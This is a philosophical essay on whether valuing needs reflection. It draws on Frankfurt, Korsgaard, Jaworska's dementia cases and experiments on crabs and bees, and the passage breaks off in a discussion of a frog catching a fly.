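Yet judgment isn't enough, as we saw with the person who admires opera but doesn't care to hear any. Watson later thought his account had been too rationalistic. Judgment may not be necessary either. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft and that he ought to turn Jim in. The principles Huck would state count against Jim's freedom, but he seems to value it anyway.

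Huck is also a difficult case for Korsgaard. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued that human beings can step back from any impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer by appealing to a "practical identity", a description under which they value themselves, such as mother, teacher or citizen. When Huck steps back, he condemns his sympathy for Jim. Korsgaard could reply that Huck is also Jim's friend and would have endorsed his sympathy if he had thought about their friendship. She may be right, but then the friendship seems to have mattered to him before he endorsed it.

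Korsgaard also thought that each practical identity needs a justification, and that the series of justifications ends when people value their own humanity, because being human is what makes them need reasons. Street thinks this takes reflection too far. In her view, asking whether one has reason to value anything at all, while setting aside everything one values, is like asking whether the Empire State Building is taller without saying than what.

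Scheffler's more complex account, in his essay *Valuing*, handles most of these cases. The opera sceptic lacks the emotions, and the unwilling addict lacks the belief and doesn't think heroin merits his longing. But Kubala's owner of a chipped mug is a counterexample if she has the emotions and looks after the mug without believing it is valuable. Scheffler could reply that she must think it valuable to her, though this may only mean that she values it.

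Dale Dorsey tests whether valuing something requires emotion with the example of Stan, a successful city lawyer who judges that it would be good for him to move to a small town near his family. Stan is so burnt out that he feels nothing about the prospect, but Dorsey thinks he still values living there. Mogensen replies that Stan probably has a disposition to feel warmly about it that his exhaustion hides. To rule this out, he imagines a Stan who isn't tired at all and loves the city's noise, but who turns glum whenever he visits the small town. This second Stan seems to be wrong that he would be better off there. But someone could accept that conclusion about what is good for him and still say that he values small-town life, even though it doesn't suit him.

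Mogensen also discusses Warren Quinn's "radio man", who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't enjoy doing it and doesn't think any good will come of it. His disposition may explain why he turns on a radio, but it doesn't make doing so sensible. Quinn thought the man lacks the thought that he is doing something good, while Declan Smithies thinks he lacks a feeling. Mogensen suggests that either would be enough. A second-order desire apparently would not be, because if the radio man also wanted his disposition to move him, without gaining either the feeling or the thought, he would just have two pointless dispositions.

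In *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, D'Arms (2014) explains that David Velleman thinks a reaction becomes valuing when a person's idea of what it makes sense to feel regulates it. On this view, someone who is merely amused by a thing doesn't yet find it funny. The person doesn't have to stop and endorse their amusement, since the regulation can happen while the feeling forms. D'Arms doubts that making sense is the right standard. A man who laughs sincerely at a story told by an attractive date may realise the next day that it wasn't funny, even by his own standards. His amusement made sense on the date, but for reasons that had little to do with whether the story was funny.

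### Blackburn on holding a value

In *Ruling Passions*, Blackburn describes valuing through several features rather than a single extra one. He thinks that to hold a value is typically to have a relatively stable attitude to something and to identify with that attitude, meaning that one is set to keep it and is troubled to see it thwarted.

Blackburn describes a staircase of attitudes, with simple likes and dislikes at the bottom. If Jane sees youths hurting a cat, she might just dislike the sight and walk on. A step higher, she is angry with them. Higher still, she has attitudes to other people's attitudes. She wants passers-by to share her anger and is pleased when they do. Near the top, she regards the matter as everyone's business and thinks badly of anyone who isn't angry. By then she is making a moral demand, but Blackburn doesn't think there is a precise step at which morality begins.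 A creature could have the lower attitudes without being capable of the higher ones, which require some idea of what others feel.

The unwilling addict also tests this account, because his craving is stable and he suffers when he can't satisfy it. For Blackburn, being set to keep an attitude must mean that the person himself would resist losing it, not just that it is hard to remove. Otherwise the addict would value heroin. The addict would take a pill that ended his craving for good, whereas a mother whose son has left home would refuse one that ended her love for him, however much she missed him. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who would try to renew his craving if it began to fade. On Blackburn's account, he does value the drug, which seems right.

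Only a creature with reflective awareness could understand the offer of the pill, but the disposition that the offer reveals doesn't obviously depend on such awareness. A believer may gradually stop seeing friends who make fun of his religion and spend more time with those who share it, without thinking, "I must protect my faith." He is disposed to keep his attitude, while the addict is not. Identification in Blackburn's sense is then a pattern in what people do and feel that they may not notice.

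This reading makes valuing possible without reflection but leaves some cases unclear. A toddler who loves her grandmother does nothing to protect that love from change, because she has no idea that it could change. Perhaps she counts as valuing her grandmother if she would be miserable without her. But the addict is miserable without heroin, so Blackburn must still explain how the toddler's misery differs. He says only that values are *typically* like this, and he may be content to leave her case open.

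### Caring without reflecting

In *Caring and Internality*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska (2007) credits Frankfurt with avoiding the usual overemphasis on reasoning about action, but thinks he still relied too much on reflection. She argues that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things, so caring must be possible without reflecting on one's motives or even evaluating anything.

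Jaworska understands caring as a complex of emotions that respond to how one thing fares over time. *Holding on to Reasons of the Heart*, by Franklin-Hall and Jaworska, gives the example of someone who cares about a university. That person worries when it is in trouble, gets angry with people who harm it, is relieved when the trouble passes and would mourn if it closed. Each emotion makes sense only as part of the pattern. Caring about something also doesn't require wanting it. A woman may not want to spend time with an unpleasant relative but be pained that she doesn't want to, which shows that she cares about the relationship.

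A philosopher who follows Jaworska gives the example of a three-year-old whose parents have given him a hamster. He calls them whenever it comes out of its little house, and asks whether it is ill when it stays inside. Before the family goes on holiday, he makes his grandmother swear to check the cage every day. He also asks for sweets in the morning, but has forgotten them an hour later. Nothing in the example suggests that he has asked himself whether the hamster is worth worrying about.

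Jaworska holds that attitudes of this kind are always a person's own. They connect her emotions, attention and plans, and help make her one continuous person, so they don't need the approval of a higher-order desire. If she is right, the regress never starts. Packard (2023), in *Marginal Agents*, reports another of her arguments, which is based on the fact that people sometimes discover that they care about something. A man may learn how much his brother matters to him only when the brother falls ill. If caring required endorsement, he would already have endorsed it and would have nothing to discover. A reflective theorist can answer that the man discovered a strong feeling, which became a value once he accepted it. But it would be strange for him to say that his brother had not mattered to him until then.

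Jaworska's account has to distinguish caring about something from being a fan of it. Some people are glad when the local team wins and disappointed when it loses, but the team isn't important to them. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska admit that it is hard to say exactly what these fans lack. They suggest that someone who cares is always alert to changes that affect what she cares about, that the feelings colour her whole mood, and that helping it strikes her as something "to be done".

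But this also describes many addicts, whose hopes and fears may follow their supply for years. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska could reply that caring is focused on the good of its object, and that addicts aren't concerned for the good of heroin. That works for people, pets and universities, but people also care about things that have no welfare, such as being able to cook. Jaworska may have to say that some unwilling addicts do care about getting high and wish they didn't. If so, the craving is as much their own as their wish to be rid of it, and Frankfurt's account seems closer to how such addicts see themselves.

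### Margo and Mrs. Rogoff

Whether people with dementia can still value things has practical consequences for them. *Advance Directives* describes Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember people's names. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He asks whether doctors should obey it now that she seems happy.

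Dworkin thought they should. His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest. People have experiential interests in pleasant experiences, such as the enjoyment Margo gets from painting. They also have critical interests in things that they think make their lives better, such as achievement, and they believe they would be making a mistake if they didn't want them. The argument then runs:

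1. To form critical interests, a person needs a sense of her life as a whole.
2. Someone in Margo's condition has lost this sense.
3. So she can't form new critical interests, and the ones she formed earlier still stand.
4. Critical interests matter more than experiential ones, so doctors should follow her earlier wishes.

Dworkin also argued from autonomy, which he understood as the ability to act from genuine preference, character or conviction. Since Margo had lost this ability, he thought respecting her autonomy meant respecting the decision she made while she still had it.

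Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of this but disputes a crucial premise in each argument. She thinks many people with dementia can still form critical interests, because a person can value something without having a view about her whole life. In this early paper, she took valuing to require that a person can give some account of what makes the thing good and recognises that her judgment could in principle change in response to better reasons. What people value also tends to affect their pride and shame.

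Her best-known case is Mrs. Rogoff, who had been an excellent cook and developed dementia in her early eighties. When her housekeeper, Fran, took over the cooking, Mrs. Rogoff became upset and agitated, so Fran found small kitchen tasks for her. According to Packard, Jaworska thinks this mattered more than missing a pleasure such as a favourite television programme, because being a good cook was part of how Mrs. Rogoff saw herself. The philosopher who gave the hamster example also describes Martha, a woman of 75 who can no longer name the day, month or year but regularly takes part in research on Alzheimer's disease. Martha says she could have refused, but if she can help herself and others, she will. This is quite a good reason, and it doesn't depend on remembering what she did last week.

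Jaworska replies to the argument from autonomy that Dworkin combined two abilities that dementia can separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes these as having values and being able to act on them in complicated circumstances. A woman may still value her family ties but have such a poor short-term memory that she can't work out how to maintain them. On Dworkin's view, this inability lets her earlier values override her present ones. Jaworska thinks it only gives other people the job of helping her, which may sometimes require overruling her. In one of her examples, a man with dementia badly wants a new truck. He also values his grandchildren's financial security but doesn't realise that buying the truck would endanger it. If nobody can talk him out of it, stopping him serves his own values.

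This dispute is partly about facts, and some of them favour Jaworska. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska cite evidence that in Alzheimer's disease empathy and the social emotions often survive until very late, or even become stronger, although some other dementias damage them early. It is less clear whether her argument protects Margo. Margo may still value painting if she would be ashamed to let a day pass without it, but if she just enjoys it while it lasts, Jaworska would have less reason to disagree with Dworkin.

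In her later work, Jaworska required only the capacity to care, which doesn't involve judging anything to be good. Her 1999 and 2007 views are easy to confuse, and Packard treats her "values" and "carings" as the same, citing Jeffrey Seidman's claim that "valuing just is caring". Mrs. Rogoff shows that a person can value things without reflecting on their life as a whole. She doesn't show that a person can value things without any reflection, because she is proud of her cooking and could presumably say why good cooking matters. The boy with the hamster is better evidence that caring doesn't require reflection, but he counts as valuing the hamster only if Seidman is right.

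### What reflective theorists can reply

A reflective theorist can therefore accept that the boy cares but deny that he values. Niko Kolodny similarly thinks that loving someone partly consists in believing that one's relationship with them makes one's concern appropriate. On his view, small children lack the concepts this belief requires, so they feel only a "proto-love" for their parents.

Franklin-Hall and Jaworska test Kolodny's view of love on Doris, a woman with Alzheimer's disease in the documentary *Complaints of a Dutiful Daughter*. Doris no longer knows that the filmmaker, Debbie, is her daughter, and when Debbie tells her, she asks how that can be. Yet she is happy that Debbie and Debbie's partner are with her, and says of her feeling for them that "there's something close that's still with me and I'm grateful for it". If Kolodny is right that love requires seeing the relationship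 as a reason for concern, and Doris can no longer see it that way, then she no longer loves her daughter. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska think love depends less on recognising reasons than Kolodny claims.

In Kolodny's example, a biographer falls in love with the woman he has written about and marries her. He then loses all memory of their relationship in an accident, but still remembers the admiring book. Kolodny expects that he would no longer love her. Kolodny may be right about the biographer, but Doris has lost similar memories and her attachment seems to have survived. She might instead be responding to two people who are kind to her now, as she would to a good nurse.

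A more moderate position is that people need reflection to give up a value, even if they don't need it to have one. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, gives the example of Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and lives contentedly in a care home. He walks around half undressed and has little privacy. This doesn't bother him, though he once thought privacy and propriety essential to living with dignity. Rebecca Dresser argues that it makes no sense to say such things still affect the well-being of patients whose mental abilities are severely impaired. Jaworska gives authority to a person's present outlook as long as he still cares about something. Mr. Amato presumably cares about his friends in the home, so on her view, too, his old values no longer count.

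Franklin-Hall thinks this treats Mr. Amato as if he had changed his mind. To revise a value, a person must still be able to understand what he used to value and why. If Mr. Amato can't do this, he hasn't rejected privacy, and his earlier opinion of it is still his last authentic one. A healthy man who has lost interest in his childhood stamp collection is different, because he could reconsider it and is answerable for having let it go. Mr. Amato's friendships and his old view of privacy can both count, since a person's values need not all come from the same period of his life.

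This division is plausible, but it separates two things that usually go together. Mr. Amato no longer feels anything when someone walks in on him, and he wouldn't defend his privacy if asked. On Blackburn's account or Scheffler's, he no longer values privacy. Franklin-Hall is asking what is good for Mr. Amato, and can say that a value a man has lost without revising it still bears on his interests, even if he no longer holds it.

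### Korsgaard on animals that do not reflect

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that things can be good or bad for animals that never reflect, although her earlier view that reflection is the source of all reasons seemed to align her with the reflective theorists. She holds that whatever is important is important to someone, so people who claim that humans matter more than other animals have to say to whom humans matter more.

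Korsgaard distinguishes a functional good, which helps a thing to work properly, from a final good, which is worth pursuing for its own sake. Sharpening is functionally good for a knife, but the knife has no experience of being sharp or blunt. An animal is aware of its condition through experiences that are "valenced", meaning positive or negative. Hunger feels bad to it and eating feels good, and it acts accordingly. She thinks that the animal's functioning therefore becomes a final good for it. She concludes that an animal regards itself as an end in itself simply by being an animal, and that people have to treat it as one.

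She still thinks reflection makes human beings different. Only they can ask whether an impulse is a good reason, and so place themselves and one another under obligations. In her terms, they are ends in themselves in an active sense, as makers of moral laws, while other animals are ends in a passive sense, because their good makes a claim on those who can recognise it. Her condition of reflective endorsement therefore applies to having reasons one can question and justify, not to having a good or experiencing things as good or bad.

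Humean constructivists can accept most of this but object to the last step. If a fox seeks its own good, that shows what matters to the fox. To conclude that everyone must respect its good, we need a further premise about what matters to us, and many people do care about foxes. The claim that an animal values itself is also doubtful. A hungry fox pursues the rabbit, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it also pursues its own good functioning. It may value the rabbit, or eating it, without having any attitude towards itself.

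## Evaluative attitudes in animals

A fox chasing a rabbit very likely never considers whether rabbits are worth chasing. Philosophers who think valuing requires reflection will say the fox wants the rabbit but doesn't value it. Street counts desires and unreflective pulls as evaluative attitudes, along with considered judgments, so on her definition the fox can have evaluative attitudes without making evaluative judgments.

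### Pulls and judgments

Street's simplest example is a bird that feels a motivational "pull" towards feeding its young. She also describes a chimpanzee that seems to experience another chimpanzee's help as counting in favour of helping in return. The other chimpanzee may have groomed it, shared food with it or supported its place in the hierarchy.

Neither animal makes what Street calls a full-fledged evaluative judgment, which requires language and the ability to question one's own judgments. A woman who feels that she owes her neighbour a favour can ask whether she really does, given that he helped her only to impress his friends. As far as anyone knows, a chimpanzee can't ask this. Street thinks that in many of our judgments, we reflectively endorse motivational tendencies that we share with other animals.

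She admits that her claims about chimpanzees need more testing. A chimpanzee that grooms whoever groomed it may just feel friendlier towards animals it has had pleasant contact with, in which case it returns favours without experiencing them as calling for a return. Her definition also requires the animal to experience the pull, so a bird that fed its chicks without experiencing anything would not have the tendency she describes. We may not be able to tell from behaviour alone whether a bird has this experience.

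### The wren's coloured world

*The Right and the Wren* (Peterson and Samuel, 2021) suggests what it might be like to have likes without being able to reflect on them. Its wren has desires and aversions that guide its behavior, but it knows little about other minds, so its likes presumably don't appear to it as its own. If a berry attracts it, the wren doesn't think that the berry is attractive to wrens but perhaps not to cats. People know that others want different things, so they can regard a craving as a fact about themselves.

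The wren seems to colour its world with feeling without being able to tell the colouring from the world. Hume's metaphor of gilding is compatible with this. Someone who had worn tinted glasses since birth would see a tinted world without having any idea of a tint. In one respect the wren is a purer case of projection than Jane, who can wonder whether she disapproves of the youths only because she is squeamish.

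In another respect, though, the wren falls short of what projectivists want to explain. On Joyce's minimal version, people experience morality as an aspect of the world that doesn't depend on their own mental states. If this requires a contrast between how things are and how one feels about them, the wren can't have this experience. The berry's attraction seems "out there" to the wren only in the sense that the wren never experiences it any other way. The wren also can't make the mistake Mackie describes, of believing that it wants the berry because the berry is good, since it has no beliefs about what it wants. It stands near the bottom of Blackburn's staircase because it has a sensibility that turns the sight of a berry into attraction but doesn't care whether other wrens feel the same.

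Peterson and Samuel think an animal would need more than intelligence to get from the wren's position to ours. Ravens may try to trick one another about where they have hidden food, and so perhaps recognise that other ravens see things differently. People also give each other a say in how to classify things, mostly in everyday conversations about what is sharp, dangerous or fit to eat. Peterson and Samuel think we come to have judgments, and not just inclinations, by sharing concepts in this way. A wren's alarm call may send other birds into hiding, but they have no say in how it classifies things. Peterson and Samuel's account of how people learn to ask what is really good is plausible. But a raven that can anticipate another raven's wants may already have some idea that preferences vary, so there are probably stages between the wren and Jane.

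### Does a frightened dog need to know that it is afraid?

In *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, Rowlands and Monsó use the term "premature meta-articulation" for the mistake of explaining a mental state by a further thought about that state, when the state could occur without it. Some philosophers would make this kind of mistake by saying that a creature with no idea of its own mental states can't like things even in the way the wren does.

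Rowlands and Monsó's clearest example is the higher-order thought theory of consciousness, on which a pain is conscious only if the creature thinks, or could think, that it is in pain. They ask whether this further thought is itself conscious. If it is, the theory assumes the consciousness it was meant to explain. If it isn't, they find it mysterious how the thought could make the pain conscious. A defender might answer that one thing can give another a property it lacks. People make a singer famous by knowing about her, for instance, although their knowledge isn't famous. But Rowlands and Monsó also argue that an unconscious thought about a pain would leave the creature unaware of the pain. Similarly, someone who believes only unconsciously that a friend is seriously ill may feel uneasy around him, but she isn't aware that he is ill.

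Rowlands and Monsó make a similar point about surprise. Donald Davidson argued that being surprised requires noticing a contrast between what you believed before and what you believe now. He thought this required the concept of belief, which no creature without language could have. Rowlands and Monsó describe a dog called Hugo who finds a large bullfrog on the patio one night, freezes, and stares at it for about thirty seconds. They think Hugo is surprised because something in him registers a mismatch between what he expected on the patio and what he found. He has to be aware of the patio but not of his beliefs about it. If this is right, he can also dislike the frog without thinking that he dislikes it.

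Emotions raise a further difficulty, already suggested by McDowell's argument about amusement. Suppose a little dog is afraid of a big one. If fear includes the thought that its object deserves to be feared, the little dog needs the idea of deserving, which it probably lacks. Rowlands and Monsó answer that this argument confuses making a judgment with tracking one. If the little dog's fear isn't misguided, it is true that the big dog ought to be feared, and the fear tracks this truth even though the little dog never judges it to be true.

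A projectivist can accept the distinction but will describe the tracking differently. On this account, the little dog's fear responds to size, teeth and growling, and the people watching call the fear warranted because they would endorse being wary of such an animal. The difference hardly matters for fear, since everyone agrees that danger is a real feature of the situation. It would matter more if someone claimed that a dog's anger at seeing another dog get all the treats tracked an injustice.

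Rowlands and Monsó give good reasons for attributing fear, surprise and dislike to dogs, but theorists who think valuing requires reflection will still not count these attitudes as valuing.

### Two theories of valence

Pains, fears, desires and moods all seem to have valence, but philosophers disagree about what valence is.

*On Valence* (Carruthers 2023) defends evaluativism, the theory that valence represents something as good or bad. When a hiker comes face to face with a grizzly bear, her brain quickly appraises the bear as a threat, which speeds up her heart, gives her an urge to run or freeze, and produces negative valence. On this view, the valence represents the bear as bad to a certain degree. She doesn't need the concept of badness for this, just as she doesn't need to count the stones in two heaps to see that one heap is larger. Carruthers takes this goodness or badness to be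 adaptive value, roughly how much something helps or harms a creature's chances of surviving and reproducing.

On this theory, valence influences decisions and learning. When people choose intuitively, they imagine their options and usually pick the one with the most positive valence overall. If the result is better than they expected, they value that sort of thing more in future. Carruthers thinks valence plays this role in almost every animal that can learn what is good for it, including snails. He also thinks valence need not be conscious.

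*Beyond good and bad* (Barlassina 2020) defends reflexive imperativism, a rival theory that Barlassina developed with Max Khan Hayward. On this view, the content of an unpleasant experience is the command "Get less of me!" and that of a pleasant one is "Get more of me!", where "me" refers to the type of experience. The hiker's fear is unpleasant because it directs her to have less of that fear, whether or not it represents the bear as bad.

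Barlassina tries to show that an experience can feel bad without presenting anything as bad. Olivia, who is hungry and has forgotten her wallet, sees a cake in a shop window. It looks wonderful to her, but her desire for it is unpleasant. Jean-Paul wakes up miserable, although nothing in his life seems bad to him. To show that an experience can also present something as bad without feeling bad, Barlassina describes a dental patient, numbed by anaesthetic, who sees in the mirror that his mouth is a mess but doesn't find the sight unpleasant.

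An evaluativist can reply that Olivia's desire represents going without the cake as bad. Barlassina answers with the example of a guitarist on her way to a concert. Her desire to play is also unsatisfied, but it feels extremely pleasant. Perhaps the difference is that the guitarist expects to get what she wants. In Jean-Paul's case, Carruthers can say that moods are general appraisals of what one's surroundings offer. Barlassina objects that evaluativists then have to amend their theory differently for each case, whereas his theory explains all of them in the same way.

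Reflexive imperativism holds that valence is always a command about one's own experience. If valence is also the basis of every decision, then everyone acts only to secure experiences for themselves, which seems false of people who die for a cause. Barlassina cites research on fighters who feel so completely at one with their group that they expect in some sense to survive in it, and suggests that they can imagine enjoying the victory after their own death. A bird that risks its life to lure a fox from its nest surely doesn't imagine anything like this. A reflexive imperativist would have to say that the bird acts to end its own distress.

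Neither theory requires reflective awareness. A creature could have a command about its experience without knowing that it has experiences, since Carruthers himself points out that "me" could work like a pointing finger, without any concept of a mind. The wren could have such commands and still not know that its likes are its own.

Both kinds of valence can count as evaluative attitudes, but towards different things. On Barlassina's theory, Street's bird favours the experience it has when it feeds its chicks, and more is needed to show that it favours the chicks' being fed. On Carruthers's theory, it favours the feeding itself, which fits Street's description better. Carruthers's kind of valence counts as an attitude because it affects what the animal chooses and learns, as well as representing something as good. The representation alone would not be enough, since a nurse can read on a chart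 that a patient is getting worse without minding.

On his theory, animals detect adaptive value. This may seem to rule out projection, but a projectivist can readily accept that some berries help wrens to survive. If valence responds to this fact but presents the berry simply as good, the wren is doing something very close to what Hume called gilding.

### Wanting without liking

The American neuroscientist Kent Berridge showed that being drawn to something and enjoying it can occur separately. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the parts of the brain involved in reward. These rats wouldn't eat and would have starved without help, but when experimenters put sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as other rats did. In another experiment, electrical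 stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat much more but didn't increase their signs of pleasure.

Berridge calls the two processes "wanting" and "liking", in quotation marks because he thinks both can occur unconsciously. Winkielman, Berridge and Sher (2011) reserve the term "conscious feelings" for what someone reports when she says, for example, that she is feeling blue. Robinson and Berridge used the distinction between "wanting" and "liking" to explain addiction. Drugs can make a person's "wanting" increasingly strong while she enjoys them no more than before, or less. This may be part of what has happened to Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

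An animal that favors something normally shows both "liking" and "wanting", but a rat that licks its lips and won't eat shows only the first, and a rat that eats without apparent pleasure shows only the second. If an evaluative attitude is any state for or against a thing, either may count. But experimenters who test how much an animal will endure to get or avoid something are mainly measuring "wanting", and can't assume that the animal also likes what it works for.

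### Crabs under electric shock

An animal can pull away from something harmful by reflex, without feeling anything. To rule this out, experimenters attach a disadvantage to escaping and see whether it changes the animal's behaviour. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood 2025) compares such experiments on crustaceans, many of them Elwood's own.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and almost never leave one unless another is available. In 2009 Mirjam Appel and Elwood gave crabs shocks inside their shells every two seconds, each stronger than the last. Crabs in a preferred kind of periwinkle shell left at an average of 17.7 volts, and crabs in a less preferred shell left at about 15. Elwood concludes that leaving the shell is a decision and not a reflex, since the crabs were weighing the shock against the quality of the shell. But the difference might also arise because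 one kind of shell transmits shocks better or is easier to climb out of.

Further experiments weaken these doubts. Appel and Elwood gave crabs ten shocks of 8 volts, twenty seconds apart, and most stayed in their shells. Twenty seconds after the last shock, they offered these crabs an empty shell of the same kind. The shocked crabs approached it sooner than unshocked ones, probed it less with their claws and were more likely to move in. Another study found similar changes a day after the shocks. A reflex doesn't last that long, so the shocks seem to have made the crabs value their old shells less.

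Magee and Elwood (2016), in *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, tested whether the smell of a predator changes how crabs respond to shocks. They raised the voltage by one volt every ten seconds, up to 25 volts, in tanks with the smell of a predator, the smell of a harmless animal, or no added smell. Only 41% of the crabs exposed to the predator's smell left their shells, compared with 80% of those exposed to the harmless animal's smell and 95% of those with no added smell. The crabs that left did so at about the same voltage in all three groups. This is slightly surprising if each crab was weighing the predator against the shock, because the predator's smell should then have made it hold out for longer. Perhaps the smell stopped some crabs from leaving at all. Either way, the response isn't a fixed reflex, but the evidence that crabs compare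 unlike things, such as pain and danger, on a common scale is weaker than the percentages suggest.

In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* (2024), Barr and Elwood found reflexes and decisions in the same animals. Shore crabs hide in dark places, so each crab headed for a shelter when they put it in a lit tank. Some crabs received a shock of 6 or 12 volts in the shelter. Shocked crabs usually ran, often deeper into the shelter, which looked like a reflex. But over twenty trials, crabs that received 12 volts became much less likely to go in. They went in more often when the tank was brightly lit, so they were apparently weighing the light against the memory of the shock. Six crabs came back out into the light after a 12-volt shock, too few to show whether brightness affected that decision.

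The crabs could also learn which shelter to avoid, within limits. When they had a choice of two shelters, most went back on the second trial to the one they had used before, even if they had been shocked there every five seconds. From the third trial on, the shocked crabs were more likely to switch. But when the experimenters let them reach only one shelter at a time, the crabs didn't learn to tell the safe shelter from the one where they were shocked.

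Shocks can make crustaceans seek the dark as well as avoid it. Crayfish and small shrimp-like amphipods that had received shocks in the open spent more time in dark refuges afterwards, and drugs that relieve anxiety in people reduced this effect. Elwood thinks these results fit what we would expect if the animals felt pain, but says none of them proves that they do. The results show that shocks can change what a crustacean seeks and avoids for hours or even a day. This is reasonable evidence of evaluative attitudes if such attitudes need not be felt.

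### Bees, heat and sugar

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) gave 41 bumblebees a choice of four feeders marked with colours. One pair always contained a 40% sugar solution. The other pair contained 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the bee. After the bees had fed at room temperature, the experimenters heated the first pair to 55°C, which is hot enough to be harmful.

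When all the feeders had the same sugar concentration, the bees made half of their feeding visits to two of them before those two were heated, and only 30% afterwards. The bees used the 40% feeders less as the sugar in the other feeders got stronger, and this decline was steeper when the 40% feeders were hot. So the bees tolerated the heat more readily when the alternative was poor. The difference in steepness was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039), so a replication would be useful.

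The bees had apparently learned from the feeders' colours or positions which ones to visit, rather than simply reacting to what they felt or tasted there. On their first trip they landed without feeding an average of 2.45 times, but on their last trip only 1.09 times, and bumblebees can't detect unscented sugar without tasting it. Gibbons and colleagues conclude that the brain makes the trade-off, using memories of heat and sugar. This is better evidence for a common scale than the hermit crabs provide, because the bees compared two very different things that they weren't yet in contact with. Gibbons and colleagues say that the result is consistent with bees feeling pain but doesn't formally prove it.

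Other experimenters have looked for moods. In 2011 Melissa Bateson and colleagues taught honeybees that one mixture of two odours came with sugar and that another, with the proportions reversed, came with bitter quinine. They shook half of the bees for a minute to simulate a predator's attack on the hive, then tested all of them on these mixtures and three in between. Bees extend their mouthparts when they expect sugar. The shaken bees were less likely to do this for the quinine mixture or the one most like it, so they seemed to expect the worst, as anxious people often do. They also had lower levels of dopamine, serotonin and a related chemical, octopamine. Bateson and colleagues concluded that honeybees could be regarded as having emotions.

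In experiments on bumblebees, an unexpected drop of sugar had the opposite effect, making the bees readier to try ambiguous options. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* argues that we can explain this "optimism" without mentioning emotions. A surprise reward may just increase a bee's appetite, so that it accepts options it would otherwise ignore. Lost appetite is a less convincing explanation for the shaken honeybees, because the effect was strongest for the mixtures linked to quinine. But shaking could have made them more cautious without making them feel anything. The honeybee experiment shows that a bee's state can change how it evaluates an uncertain prospect. This is more than a reflex, but it doesn't show whether the bee compares sugar and quinine on a single scale or feels anxious.

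Learning alone doesn't settle the matter either. The review *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that fruit flies avoid an odour after a single pairing with an electric shock and still remember it a day later. If remembering and avoiding a harmful thing is enough for pain, then fruit flies feel pain.

### Does a common scale need feeling?

The bumblebee experiment would be strong evidence that bees have feelings if animals could compare heat with sugar only by feeling how good or bad each one is. The philosopher Walter Veit has defended a theory that would support this inference. He thinks consciousness first evolved in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when animals acquired bodies that could move in many ways. To choose efficiently between heading for food, fleeing a predator and getting out of the cold, such an animal had to rank these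 options on a common scale. Veit thinks that feeling good or bad provided this scale, and that the first conscious animals had these feelings without any conscious sights or sounds.

In *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, Pober accepts that these animals needed a common scale but denies that they had to feel anything to have one. He relies partly on experiments by Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, who showed people happy or angry faces too briefly to notice. The participants reported no change in how they felt, but thirsty participants poured themselves more of a fruit drink after happy faces than a control group did, and less after angry ones. In a second experiment, people took a sip of the drink and rated it as tastier and worth more money after happy faces. Pober concludes that people can have unconscious affect that does everything conscious affect does. He expects that unconscious affect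 evolved first, because he thinks it is simpler and uses fewer resources.

These experiments don't fully support that conclusion. A participant may feel slightly better and not notice, or forget by the time the experimenter asks. Even if the participants felt nothing, they also have conscious pleasures, and their unconscious pleasures might depend on these. Veit could also deny that feeling is an addition that uses extra resources. If certain ways of evaluating things are conscious by their nature, the same process could not have evolved in a form that saved resources by leaving out the feeling.

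Pober's argument from memory is better. Feelings pass, so an animal can learn from discomfort only if it stores what caused the discomfort and what relieved it. In mammals, the brain's reward system does this. It predicts how rewarding something will be, compares the prediction with what happens, and adjusts the stored value. We are not conscious of these adjustments. In one experiment, people's brains responded more strongly to larger sums of money even though the amounts were on screen too briefly to see consciously. Pober thinks a system for storing values, and probably one for updating them, came before feelings of pleasure and pain.

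One objection is that a reward must be pleasant, so a reward system would need feelings from the start. Pober answers that in Berridge's account the reward system gets its input from unconscious "liking". Veit, in *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, has since defended his view that evaluation came first against other critics, including one who thinks prediction is more basic. To answer Pober, he would have to show how an animal benefits from *feeling* the values on its scale, beyond the benefit of having the scale.

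This argument also applies to the experiments on crabs and bees. The results that most clearly rule out reflexes, such as the hermit crabs' interest in new shells a day later or the bumblebees' use of colours, depend on memory. A system for storing values could explain these same results without any feeling. So experiments that show more clearly that an animal has learned what to seek and avoid may provide less evidence about whether it feels anything.

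If Carruthers is right that valence need not be conscious, a bumblebee can have an evaluative attitude to hot sugar without feeling anything about it. Street would call this a basic evaluative tendency only if the bee experienced some pull towards the sugar, and Korsgaard would not say that the sugar was good from the bee's own point of view.

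## Whether valuing needs a mind: reflexes, bacteria and living systems

A bumblebee that learns to avoid a hot feeder may feel nothing about it, but it has a brain that stores what it found there. A frog can snap at a fly in what looks like a reflex, and a bacterium has no nerve cells. If either values its food, valuing needs either no mind or only a simple one.

### The frog and the fly

The case for the frog begins with an ordinary value judgment. Suppose a bigot calls Hans a "kraut". His remark has a cognitive part, the belief that Hans is German, and a non-cognitive part, contempt. It also links the two, because the bigot treats Hans's being German as a reason to despise him. A frog's snap seems to have the same structure:

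1. To value something is to respond to it positively or negatively.
2. A response is positive or negative if it has a cognitive part, a non-cognitive part and a reason that links them.
3. When a frog snaps at a fly, it registers something edible and snaps, and the fly's being edible is a reason to snap.
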